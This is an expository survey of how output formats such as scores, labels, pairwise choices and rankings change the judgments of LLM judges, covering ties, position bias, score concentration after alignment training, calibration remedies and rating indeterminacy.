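# How output format changes the judgments of language models

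## Output formats, ties and alignment training

Developers now often use large language models instead of human readers to evaluate text, for example to decide which of two chatbots answers better or which of a million training examples to keep. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. They also ask models to rate opinion statements, fill in surveys or choose between courses of action in a moral dilemma. In each case the model produces a judgment, meaning an evaluation of something. Whoever writes the prompt chooses the output format, which is the form the judgment must take: a number, a word from a fixed list, a choice between two options, an ordering, or free text. The same model often judges differently when the format changes.

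### One pair of answers, four formats

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives an example with two short stories, A and B, written for the same request. The judge, a language model, reads each story alone and rates it from 1 to 5 (pointwise scoring). Its most probable score is 5 for both stories, so the printed scores are tied. But the model computes a probability for every possible score before it prints one. The average score, weighted by these probabilities, is 3.84 for A and 3.31 for B, which indicates a preference for A that the printed scores are too coarse to show.

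A score conveys a level. Two 5s mean that both stories are good, which a comparison between them could not establish. But a score loses any difference smaller than one step of the scale, and the resulting ties are common. On RewardBench, a collection of about 3,000 answer pairs with known preferences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs with a nine-point scale, and those of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B tied on 35%. The probability-weighted average scores still picked the preferred answer in about 70% of these ties, where guessing would give 50%. A 99-point scale reduced Llama's ties to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose slightly, to 20%. Extra points on a scale help only if the judge uses them, and many judges give a few scores too often (score concentration, which the next section covers).

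Now suppose the judge must label each story "poor", "acceptable" or "excellent". Each label describes the story's quality in words, which a score of 4 does not. But with three labels instead of five scores, even more pairs will tie, and the judge's resolution (its ability to tell apart items that really differ) will look worse than it is.

In a pairwise choice, the judge sees both stories in one prompt and names the better one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used a typical wording: "Return exactly one label: A, B, or tie." This format can register the small preference for A that the scores rounded away, but it cannot show how far apart the stories are, or whether A is excellent or merely less bad than B. If the prompt offers no "tie" label or other way to abstain, it is a forced choice, and a judge that finds the stories equal must still name one. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) proved in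 *BayesJudge* that no amount of forced-choice data reveals how often this happens. For example, a judge that picks A 70% of the time might never find the stories equal, or it might find them equal 90% of the time and pick A in 70% of those cases and 70% of the rest.

A ranking differs from a pairwise choice only when there is a third story, C. A full ranking such as A, C, B settles all three comparisons at once and is always consistent, whereas separate pairwise choices can form a cycle in which A beats C, C beats B and B beats A. But a ranking doesn't show the size of the gaps, so A might be slightly better than C and C far better than B. Free text could express all of this ("A is more vivid, but B has the better ending"), but someone must turn it into a verdict before anything can be counted.

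Several of these formats allow a neutral answer: "tie", "depends", "neutral", or the midpoint of a scale. A tie between two scores is not necessarily neutral. The two 5s above are tied at the top of the scale, which is the opposite of central tendency, the overuse of a scale's middle.

Sorting a judge's scores produces pairwise choices and rankings, which can be compared with the ones the judge gives directly. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with several capable aligned models. Pairwise choices derived from scores matched direct pairwise choices 88.7% of the time, so roughly one in nine changed with the format. Rankings derived from scores matched direct rankings about as often, and pairwise choices agreed with rankings in 95% of cases. Weaker judges were less consistent across formats.

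### Comparing two rankings

The usual measure of agreement between two orderings is Kendall's tau. It is the number of pairs of items that both orderings arrange the same way, minus the number they arrange in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones. If people rank three stories A, B, C and a judge ranks them B, A, C, the orderings agree that A beats C and that B beats C, but disagree about A and B. Tau is then (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

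With three items and no ties, tau can take only four values (1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1), so swapping two neighbours in an otherwise correct ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.33. If the judge had declared A and B equal, the pair would count neither for nor against, and the simple formula would give 2/3. A common variant, tau-b, also shrinks the denominator when there are ties, and gives 0.82. Either way, the judge scores higher by calling A and B equal than by ranking them wrongly, so when a study reports that a format with more ties agrees better with people, the ties themselves may explain some of the difference.

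### Position bias

Pairwise prompts have to show one answer before the other, and judges may favour an answer because of its position. This position bias can look exactly like a preference. If a judge picks A 80% of the time when A comes first, it might strongly prefer A, or it might mildly prefer A and also favour whichever answer comes first. Only testing the reversed order can distinguish these explanations. Zhang and colleagues separate preference from position bias using log-odds, assuming that position shifts them by a constant amount. The preference is the average of the log-odds for A in the two orders, and the position bias is half their difference. If A wins 80% of the time in first place (odds of 4 to 1) and 50% in second place (odds of 1 to 1), the underlying preference is 2 to 1, and first place doubles the odds.

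The standard check for position bias is to ask the judge to compare the answers in both orders. Most evaluators then apply the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which is simpler than computing log-odds. They accept a verdict if it is the same in both orders and record a tie if it isn't. The rule is sensible, but it records ties that the judge never declared. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) separates these ties by cause, using two differently worded prompts in both orders, or four calls per pair. With Google's Gemma as the judge, 232 of 240 even splits at one setting came from the model choosing the same position all four times, so those ties are evidence about the prompt layout more than about the answers.

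The effect of answer order varies widely between judges. On 1,120 answer pairs, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that verdicts failed to reverse properly when the answers were swapped in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen model and 76% for Llama-3-8B. The best current judges show little of this bias. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the answers and subtracted the verdict changes that occur even when the same prompt is run twice. After this correction, five LLM judges from 2026 changed at most 6 verdicts in 100, while two models from the 2024 generation changed 21 and 37. All eight typed decision models they tested also had the bias. These are a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text.

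Swapping the order of the two answers mostly changes close verdicts, at least in some judges. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict on 1.5% of RewardBench pairs and 0.9% of pairs from the harder JudgeBench, and never when its stated confidence was 90% or more. JEV, a typed decision model, changed its verdict on 3.7% and 11.1%, and its confidence was below 90% in 92 of those 95 cases. A position effect of constant size would produce this pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro is different, since about half of its reversals came with confidence of 90% or more, so either position affects it strongly or its stated confidence means little.

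Pointwise scoring avoids bias from the order of answers, because the judge sees only one, but it can still have position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores affects which one the judge picks.

### Alignment training and cautious answers

All the judges so far are aligned models, and alignment training may be one reason a model defaults to a neutral answer. A base model has learned only to predict text, so if someone asks it which of two stories is better, it may well continue with a third story. Instruction tuning trains it further on examples of requests with good responses. Preference tuning then trains it on comparisons between responses. In an early version, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four responses, a second model (the reward model) learned to predict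 their picks, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Developers usually discard ties. For example, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the developers of Llama 3 removed pairs with similar responses before DPO. The model is then trained on something close to forced choices, with the difficult cases left out.

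If raters approve of careful, balanced answers, a model trained on their approval could learn balance as a general habit and give more ties, midpoints and "it depends" answers when it judges. The best-known support for this hypothesis comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early assistant trained in this way. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. The developers suspected that it answered this way because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. However, they picked the example by hand and did not count how often the model hedged.

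Later evidence points the other way. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models trained with human feedback used more phrases of certainty than of doubt, while base and instruction-tuned models did the reverse. In the human preference data used for such training, 5.0% of rejected texts and 4.5% of chosen ones contained hedges. This gap is small but consistent with the behavior of reward models, whose accuracy fell by 22.6% on average in *One Bias After Another* (2026) when the correct answer contained an expression of uncertainty. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a conceptual essay, argues that human feedback teaches models to sound confident whether or not they know.

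Both may be right about different raters and instructions. But these studies concern the wording of answers, and a model can write assertive prose and still choose "tie" whenever the prompt offers it. Few studies run a proper test, which would put the same question, in the same format, to a base model and its aligned version.

### Two reasons for more ties

If the aligned version declares more ties in that test, it might be detecting less difference between the answers, or it might be detecting the same difference but applying a higher threshold for choosing a winner. The cautious-answer hypothesis is about the threshold, so a tie rate alone is not enough to test it, because either change could produce more ties.

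A model of paired comparisons that Rao and Kupper published in 1967 keeps them separate. Give the two answers strengths p and q. Without ties, the first wins with probability p/(p + q), the standard Bradley–Terry model. Rao and Kupper reasoned, as Chen and colleagues recount, that a judge has a "threshold of sensory perception" and declares a tie when the difference it perceives falls below it. Perception is noisy, so the same pair can land on either side of the threshold on different occasions. Call the threshold t, with t at least 1. In the form given by *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), the outcomes are:

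P(first wins) = p / (p + tq)

P(second wins) = q / (q + tp)

P(tie) = whatever remains

When t = 1, there are no ties and the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. If p = 2 and q = 1, the first answer is twice as strong as the second. With t = 1.5, the first answer wins 2/3.5 of the time, or 57%, the second wins 1/4 of the time, or 25%, and the remaining 18% are ties. With t = 3, the same pair ties 46% of the time.

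| Strengths p and q | Threshold t | First wins | Second wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1.5 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| 2 and 1 | 3 | 40% | 14% | 46% |
| 1 and 1 | 1.5 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 1 and 1 | 2.7 | 27% | 27% | 46% |

In the third row, the threshold stays at 1.5 but there is no difference in strength. Ties rise only from 18% to 20%, which is the most this threshold allows, because the share of ties is always highest for equal strengths, where it equals (t − 1)/(t + 1). A smaller perceived difference therefore cannot by itself explain a jump from 18% to 46%. The threshold must have risen to at least about 2.7.

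But the second and fourth rows have the same tie rate for different reasons, which can be told apart by the remaining verdicts. If the judge has only become more demanding, the stronger answer still wins most of the decided cases, 40 against 14, whereas if the judge can no longer distinguish the answers, the decided cases split evenly. An experimenter who wants to know why ties increased therefore has to count the wins as well, and collect them in both orders, because a judge that favours one position will otherwise distort the split. In a test with many different pairs, "first" should mean the answer that people prefer, not the one that appears first in the prompt.

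The exact figures depend on the statistical model. In Davidson's rival model of 1970, which Chen and colleagues also describe, decided verdicts on the same pair stay at 2 to 1 however many ties there are. If the pair ties 18% of the time, removing the difference between the answers raises that only to about 19%, so a rise to 46% again requires a more demanding judge. Other models also separate the perceived difference from the judge's threshold for calling a tie. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fits verdicts of "A wins", "tie" and "B wins" with one number for the perceived difference and separate cutoffs for where a tie begins and ends, and it lets people and LLM judges have different cutoffs. A single threshold for all pairs may be too simple, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) lets it vary from one pair of chatbots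 to the next. None of these models can show whether a given tie is correct, because two answers may be equally good, equally bad, or different in ways that the judge failed to notice.

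## Numerical scores before and after alignment training

In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that four base models and their aligned versions gave on the same tasks. They expected the aligned models' scores to be more concentrated, because earlier research had found that alignment training makes a model's outputs less diverse.

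### Four pairs of models, three tasks

The models were Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, all small and released in 2023 or 2024. They rated machine translations in seven language pairs, with 1,000 translations per pair. They also rated corrections of ungrammatical sentences, in one English and two Japanese datasets of more than 3,000 items each, and the difficulty of a given word in a sentence, in nine languages. People had already scored every item, so Sato and colleagues could check how well the models' scores agreed with human ones, as well as how widely the models' scores spread.

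Sato and colleagues prompted each model to answer with only a score from 0 to 9. Each model scored each item ten times at a temperature of 0.7. (Higher temperatures make less probable answers more common.) The researchers discarded answers that were not numbers, changed numbers below 0 to 0 and numbers above 9 to 9, and averaged the results.

Because of this averaging, low concentration in a base model's scores is not a sign of good judgment. Suppose a base model ignores the translation and prints random digits. Averages of ten such digits form a bell curve around 4.5, with no concentration on any one score, but they contain no information about the translations. Sato and colleagues suggest that something like this may have happened, since base models follow instructions poorly.

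### Kurtosis as a measure of concentration

Sato and colleagues measured concentration by kurtosis, which is high when most scores lie very close together and a few lie far away. For scores with mean m and standard deviation s:

kurtosis = average of ((score − m) / s)⁴ − 3

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0, and an even spread over the whole scale has about −1.2. If a judge gives an 8 to 90% of translations and a 5 to the rest, the kurtosis is 5.1. If it gives an 8 to 99% of them, the kurtosis is 95. The rise is steep because the standard deviation shrinks as the scores bunch together, which puts the few remaining 5s many standard deviations from the mean, and kurtosis raises that distance to the fourth power.

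Kurtosis does not measure where scores cluster. Clusters of the same shape at 2, 5 or 8 give the same value, so only the distribution itself can show whether a judge has shifted towards the middle of the scale. Kurtosis can also miss concentration. A judge that gives half the items a 3 and the other half an 8 uses only two of the ten scores, yet its kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible value. A large rise in kurtosis is good evidence that a judge has come to favour one score, but a fall does not show that it uses the scale evenly.

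### A favourite score near 8

The largest increases came in English–German translation, where the human scores had a kurtosis of 1.48. The table also gives Pearson's correlation with the human scores, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

| English–German translation | Kurtosis, base | Kurtosis, aligned | Correlation, base | Correlation, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
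| Mistral | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Llama | 2.53 | 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 4.21 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The paper's main results table gives a kurtosis of 21.05 for aligned Qwen, but this appears to be a misprint that repeats the Llama value above it. Two later tables give 4.21, which is the figure used in the table here.

Alignment training pulled the models' scores towards 8, far above the scale's midpoint of 4.5. This differs from central tendency, where judges avoid taking sides by scoring near the middle. Translation quality alone doesn't explain the clustering around 8, because the distribution of human scores differed a lot between language pairs, while the aligned models' distributions had very similar shapes.

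Other aligned judges also concentrate their scores near the top of the scale, though not always on the same numbers. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges asked for a whole number from 1 to 10 mostly answered between 7 and 9. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which covers solutions to research-level mathematics problems, two Qwen3 judges gave scores close to 10 most of the time. Two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used a broad part of the same scale, so alignment training does not always lead to strong concentration.

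### Where concentration rose and where it did not

English–German is an extreme case. Across all three tasks, kurtosis was higher after alignment in 57 of 76 comparisons, and the increases were unevenly distributed:

| Comparisons in which kurtosis rose | Gemma | Mistral | Llama | Qwen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 15 of 28 |
| Grammar correction | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 12 of 12 |
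| Word difficulty | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 30 of 36 |

In translation, kurtosis rose after alignment mostly in Gemma and Mistral. Qwen's rose only for English–German, and Llama's only for English–German and English–Chinese. Some of the falls are hard to interpret. For example, aligned Llama's kurtosis for Romanian–English was −1.45, which is lower than an even spread would give and usually means that scores cluster around two separate values.

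For translations from Nepali and Sinhala, kurtosis rose only in Gemma, to just 0.45 and 1.97. Sato and colleagues suggest that alignment training had less effect on how the models score these languages because the alignment data contain little text in them. Their word-difficulty results don't fit this explanation, because kurtosis rose in all four models for Sinhala (from 2.22 to 18.41 in Llama) but in only one for English, the fewest for any language.

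### Agreement with people

Although the aligned models gave certain scores disproportionately often, their scores usually correlated better with human scores than the base models' did. The correlation was higher after alignment in 24 of 28 comparisons for translation, 8 of 12 for grammar correction and 33 of 36 for word difficulty. A model that gives mostly 8s can still be useful if the few items it scores higher or lower are ones that people also score higher or lower.

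The four exceptions in translation all came from Gemma, in the only four language pairs where its kurtosis was above 9. In grammar correction, Llama's scores agreed less with human judgments after alignment on all three datasets. Extreme concentration of scores can apparently cancel out the benefit of following instructions better. However, Mistral's correlation for English–German rose from 0.11 to 0.20 even though its kurtosis rose to 53.

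Among aligned models, higher kurtosis went with lower agreement, with a correlation of −0.60 in both translation and grammar correction. In translation, the correlation was still −0.58 without Gemma's extreme English–German result. Sato and colleagues therefore propose using kurtosis to choose a judge when no human scores are available. Their results support this fairly well. In all ten translation and grammar datasets, the two aligned models with the lowest kurtosis were also the two that agreed best with people. In word difficulty, this was true for only six of the nine languages. These results do not show that concentrated scores cause poor agreement, since a model may concentrate its scores because it can't distinguish good translations from bad ones.

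### Three attempts to spread the scores

If concentrated scores hide differences that the judge has detected, spreading them out should improve agreement with people. Sato and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with the aligned models, using English–German translation and the English grammar data.

The simplest approach was to change the temperature. Among the settings tested (0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3), higher temperatures reduced kurtosis, especially in the models with the most concentrated scores. But agreement was best near the usual settings, at 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the other three models, and very high temperatures could reduce it. A higher temperature makes the judge's less probable scores more frequent whether or not they suit the item, so it adds noise along with variety.

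The second remedy, calibration, gives less weight to scores that the judge uses too often. Let y₁ to yₙ be the valid scores among the ten samples for an item. The plain average is replaced by a weighted one:

ŷ = Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = [q(yᵢ) / p(yᵢ)] / Σⱼ [q(yⱼ) / p(yⱼ)]

Here p(y) is how often the judge gives the score y overall, which Sato and colleagues estimated from 1,000 samples. q(y) is how often people give that score, which they estimated by fitting a smooth curve to human scores. Suppose a judge gives 8 in 80% of cases and 5 in 10%, while people give 8 in 20% and 5 in 10%. Each 8 then has a relative weight of 0.25 and each 5 a weight of 1. If the ten samples for a translation are eight 8s and two 5s, the plain average is 7.4 and the calibrated score is 6.5. But if all ten samples are 8s, the calibrated score is still 8, because calibration only reweights the scores that appear in the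 samples.

For English–German, calibration reduced kurtosis in all four models, for example from 52.92 to 3.39 in Mistral. Agreement rose slightly for Llama (from 0.35 to 0.38), hardly changed for Gemma and Qwen, and fell for Mistral (from 0.20 to 0.15). The results for grammar correction were less consistent, as the next table shows.

The third remedy was to ask for scores from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 100 instead of 0 to 9. The table lists kurtosis first, then the correlation with human scores.

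| English grammar correction | 0–9 | 0–9, calibrated | 1–5 | 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.03; 0.43 | 2.09; 0.43 | −0.58; 0.45 | 5.38; 0.44 |
| Mistral | 8.49; 0.25 | 0.11; 0.30 | 1.95; 0.33 | 12.09; 0.33 |
| Llama | 3.51; 0.18 | 0.99; 0.02 | 0.73; 0.25 | 2.24; 0.18 |
| Qwen | 2.20; 0.37 | 8.16; 0.35 | 2.13; 0.35 | 4.63; 0.30 |

The 1–5 range reduced kurtosis in all four models and improved agreement with people in three. Calibration reduced Llama's kurtosis by more than two thirds but removed nearly all of its agreement with people. Mistral's agreement was equally good with 1–5 and 1–100, although its kurtosis was 1.95 with 1–5 and 12.09 with 1–100.

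In English–German translation, Llama's and Qwen's scores agreed best with human scores on the original 0–9 range. Gemma did best with 1–100, where its correlation with human scores rose from 0.08 to 0.14, a larger gain than either of the other remedies produced. But the base version of Gemma reached 0.33 without any remedy. Sato and colleagues consider changing the range the most promising of the three remedies. They add that the best range depends on the model and the task, so finding it requires some items that people have already scored.

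### Newer evidence on score ranges

Later work with more judges has not settled on one best range. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, across six benchmarks combined, judges agreed most with people on a 0–5 scale and least on a 0–10 scale, which fits the grammar results above. But *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that the best range depended on the combination of judge and dataset.

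Changing the range also changes the judgments. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five recent aligned models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales. They converted all scores to a common range and divided it into low, middle and high thirds. Changing only the number of points on the scale moved scores by about a tenth of the range on average and put 18% of texts in a different third. Detailed scoring instructions did not reduce these shifts. When rating toxicity on scales with negative numbers, such as −5 to +5, the models appeared to read 0 as "not toxic", although the prompt defined it as the middle, and they put many more texts in the high third.

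A more general remedy is to use the probabilities a judge assigns to all the possible scores, as Wang and colleagues did. Liu and colleagues found that this usually works better than taking a single score. Wang and colleagues also found that when judges write out their reasoning before scoring, they often put nearly all the probability on one score, and that leaving out the reasoning often improved the results. Sato and colleagues averaged ten samples, which is a rough version of the same remedy, but the scores were still strongly concentrated.

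Spreading out a judge's scores may not be enough to make them match human scores. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) studied answers to health questions in three Indian languages and found that the typical off-the-shelf judge's scores had less than half the spread of human scores. They then trained three judges further on human ratings. The spread rose from about a third of the human spread to slightly above it, but the correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. The training mostly made the judges' scores more varied, without making the judges much better at recognising which answers people preferred.

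### Scores that avoid the ends of the scale

Some judges do avoid extreme scores. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri et al., 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on the Clock Drawing Test, in which patients draw a clock face and clinicians look for signs of cognitive impairment. Scores range from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The test set had 597 drawings, about 100 for each score. All four models are aligned, and there were no base versions for comparison.

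The models' scores tended to be less extreme than the clinicians'. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that clinicians had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that they had scored 5. The overused scores were 1 and 4 rather than the middle ones, so the pattern is more an avoidance of the extremes than a preference for the middle. The models from Google and Anthropic showed this pattern more strongly, and it also appeared in a separate set of drawings from Thailand.

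Some movement towards the centre of the scale is unavoidable, since any error on a drawing that deserves a 0 or a 5 has to go in that direction. A conventional image model trained on clock drawings erred towards the centre on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. The difference of 8.4 percentage points is much smaller than GPT-5's figure alone suggests.

Adding 30 scored example drawings to the prompt, five for each score, raised GPT-5's accuracy on drawings that deserved a 5 from 22% to 52%, and on those that deserved a 0 from 35% to 41%. The pattern weakened but did not disappear. The results got worse when all medical language was removed to test whether it was making the model cautious about anything resembling a diagnosis. Accuracy on the best drawings fell to 5%.

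They conclude that GPT-5 can recognise when extreme scores apply but is reluctant to give them. As evidence, they point out that it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4. But it gave a 5 to only 22 of the same number of drawings that deserved a 5. A judge that could tell the two groups apart but was reluctant to give a 5 would still give it more often to the better drawings. GPT-5 therefore seems to have distinguished poorly between the two groups, which would also explain why examples helped so much at the top of the scale. Their explanation fits the bottom of the scale better. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about 34 of the 97 drawings that deserved it and to only 2 that deserved a 1, so it could distinguish those groups but set a strict threshold for a 0.

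The researchers suggest that alignment training may cause models to avoid extreme scores, because human raters also avoid them and a model trained on their preferences could learn to do the same. Their experiment can't test this because it didn't include base models.

### Habits that base models already have

Some evidence suggests that models avoid the ends of a scale even before alignment training. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) gave the base model Qwen3-4B-Base a prompt with a few examples and asked it to answer questions and predict the scores from 0 to 9 that GPT-5.4 would give its answers for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. Its predictions were better when GPT-5.4's score was middling than when it was very low or very high.

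This is weak evidence for central tendency, because almost any imprecise judge would produce the same result. A model that always predicted a 5 would never be off by more than 5 points, and would do best on middling answers without judging anything. The paper's two complete examples suggest instead that the base model's most common score is high. In both, the base model gave itself an 8 for helpfulness and for correctness, while GPT-5.4 gave it a 1 or a 2. Two selected examples can't establish a habit, but they show that a base model can produce the generous 8s that Sato and colleagues found after alignment.

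The same experiment shows that further training does not always make a model worse at the extremes of the scale. The researchers trained the base model on GPT-5.4's scores for its answers and oversampled the rarer low and high scores. Afterwards, the model's predictions were about as good at the ends of the scale as in the middle. How training affects a judge's use of the scale may depend a good deal on which scores the training data contain.

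Asking for a random number separates the effects of alignment from earlier habits more cleanly, because there is no quality to judge. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random number from 0 to 10. The four aligned versions strongly favoured 7. The base model's answers were much more evenly spread, though 7 was still the most common. Of the aligned versions, the one trained only on example responses came closest to an even spread, which suggests that preference tuning adds to the effect of instruction tuning.

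Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, compared 15 base models with their tuned versions by calculating the probability of every possible answer. Tuning made the answers less evenly distributed in all 15 pairs. When choosing a random number from 1 to N, the base models already gave each end of the range only 0.30 to 0.60 times as often as an average number in between, and the tuned models almost never gave either end. The tuned models did not consistently avoid the midpoint, and when the range was 1 to 5, their most frequent answer was nearly always the midpoint, 3. Tuning also made the models avoid round numbers, which the base models did not do. If scoring works similarly, alignment training probably strengthens some habits and creates others. But a scoring prompt asks for a judgment and, unlike a request for a random number, gives the model reasons to prefer one number over another.

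### What the comparison left out

Sato and colleagues could not tell which part of alignment training caused the concentration, because the developers of the four models have not published all their methods and data. They also tested only numerical scores, and say the effect of alignment on labels and rankings is unresolved. An anonymous manuscript, *Effect of Alignment on Non-Numeric LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, claims to resolve this question, but its results come from a simulation that used no language model. Its author set the chance of an unwarranted tie by hand, at 5% for base models, 10% after instruction tuning and 22% after preference tuning, and reported the resulting rise in ties as a finding.

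## Category labels: one label, several labels or the model's own word

Developers often ask a judge for a category instead of a number, such as "toxic" or "not toxic" for a chatbot's answer. A judge can overuse a label just as it can overuse a score. Labels also create a problem that scores don't, because an item may fit two of them or none.

### When two labels fit

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied rating indeterminacy, which occurs when a careful rater could defend more than one label for an item. Toxicity is a typical case because it depends on context. "You animal" may be an insult from a stranger and praise from a teammate, so a rater who sees only the words might find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable. If the task accepts only one label, the rater has to choose and may do so by habit. Some raters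 call anything doubtful toxic, while others reserve the label for clear cases.

The alternative is to ask for every label that the rater finds reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues call a response set. With two labels there are three possible response sets: only "toxic", only "not toxic", or both. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes how response sets turn into single labels:

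O = Fθ

Here θ lists how common each response set is, and O lists how often raters pick each label when they must choose one. F is a translation matrix. It gives the probability that a rater with a certain response set picks a certain label. (The full model has another matrix for mistakes, such as lapses of attention.) A rater who finds only one label reasonable picks that label, so with two labels the only open question is f, the share of "both" cases in which the rater picks "toxic":

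P(picks "toxic") = P(only "toxic") + f × P(both)

P(picks "not toxic") = P(only "not toxic") + (1 − f) × P(both)

Suppose 100 people rate the remark. 20 find only "toxic" reasonable, 40 find only "not toxic" reasonable, and 40 find both reasonable. If everyone must choose one label and a quarter of those who find both reasonable choose "toxic", the result is 30 "toxic" labels and 70 "not toxic" labels. Suppose we also sample two LLM judges 100 times each. Judge X's samples have the same 20/40/40 split as the people, but it usually picks "toxic" when both labels fit. Judge Y rates "toxic" as reasonable much less often, but always picks it when both labels fit.

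| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both | f | Forced label "toxic" | "Toxic" is reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.25 | 30% | 60% |
| Judge X | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.75 | 50% | 60% |
| Judge Y | 10% | 70% | 20% | 1 | 30% | 30% |

Judge Y matches the people's forced labels perfectly and judge X is 20 points off, even though only X shares their view. If a website removes remarks that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic, the people and judge X would remove this remark, but judge Y would keep it.

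Forced labels alone can't reveal the problem, because infinitely many mixtures of response sets produce the same 30% and 70%. *BayesJudge* proved a similar result for forced choices between two answers.

### Choosing a judge by its forced labels

Developers usually choose the judge that agrees best with human labels. Guerdan and colleagues tested this method on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. The judges it selected performed up to 31% worse at their later task than judges selected using response sets. That task was either to make the same keep-or-remove decisions as people or to estimate how many outputs have some property.

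In the earlier, more detailed version, Guerdan and colleagues asked each of eight models for both forced labels and response sets, ten times per item. They then estimated how often a judge that had picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. In the example above, this rate is 43% for people (30 of the 70 who picked "not toxic") and 20% for judge X. In a task about the fluency of summaries, it ranged from 10% to 53% across the models. All eight models are aligned, and most date from 2024 or before.

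The experiment's evidence about people is weaker. The datasets contained only forced labels from people, so the researchers simulated the human response sets by assuming that people's habits fell within the range found among the judges. Nobody measured whether people differ from a judge as much as judges differ from one another, so the 31% shows only how much can go wrong if they do.

In the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one standard agreement measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo increased the bias by 28 percentage points, even when the simulation assumed that people had found only their chosen label reasonable. In another task, one judge had both the highest agreement and the lowest bias.

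The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" label and tell raters to use it whenever both of the other labels are reasonable. A single choice then carries as much information as a response set. Developers who remove neutral answers like "maybe" to make a judge more decisive may therefore lose information. For datasets that already contain forced labels, Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both a forced label and a response set for a small sample of items and using these pairs to estimate F. In their simulations, 100 pairs worked almost as well as complete response sets.

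### Yes-or-no answers and ratings

In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) compared two-label answers with ratings in five aligned models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The models played survey respondents with given profiles. They judged 210 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and the sentiment of 213 news headlines. They rated the statements from 0 to 10 and the headlines from 1 to 6. Lu and colleagues counted the upper half of each scale as support or positive sentiment.

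| Task | Format | Supportive or positive |
|---|---|---|
| Value statements | Rating | 74.5% |
| Value statements | "Yes" means support | 60.7% |
| Value statements | "1" means support | 65.7% |
| Value statements | "0" means support | 58.7% |
| Headlines | Rating | 39.9% |
| Headlines | "K" or "L" means positive | 24.6% |
| Headlines | "Yes" means positive | 23.2% |
| Headlines | "No" means positive | 59.3% |

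Lu and colleagues conclude that models lean negative when they have only two labels. The best evidence comes from the headlines, which people had also rated. Compared with the human ratings, the models' two-label answers were too negative, while their own ratings had no consistent lean. The value statements had no human ratings for comparison. The 14-point gap between the models' ratings and their yes-or-no answers shows that the formats disagree, but it could arise because the ratings are too generous, as many scores in the previous section were.

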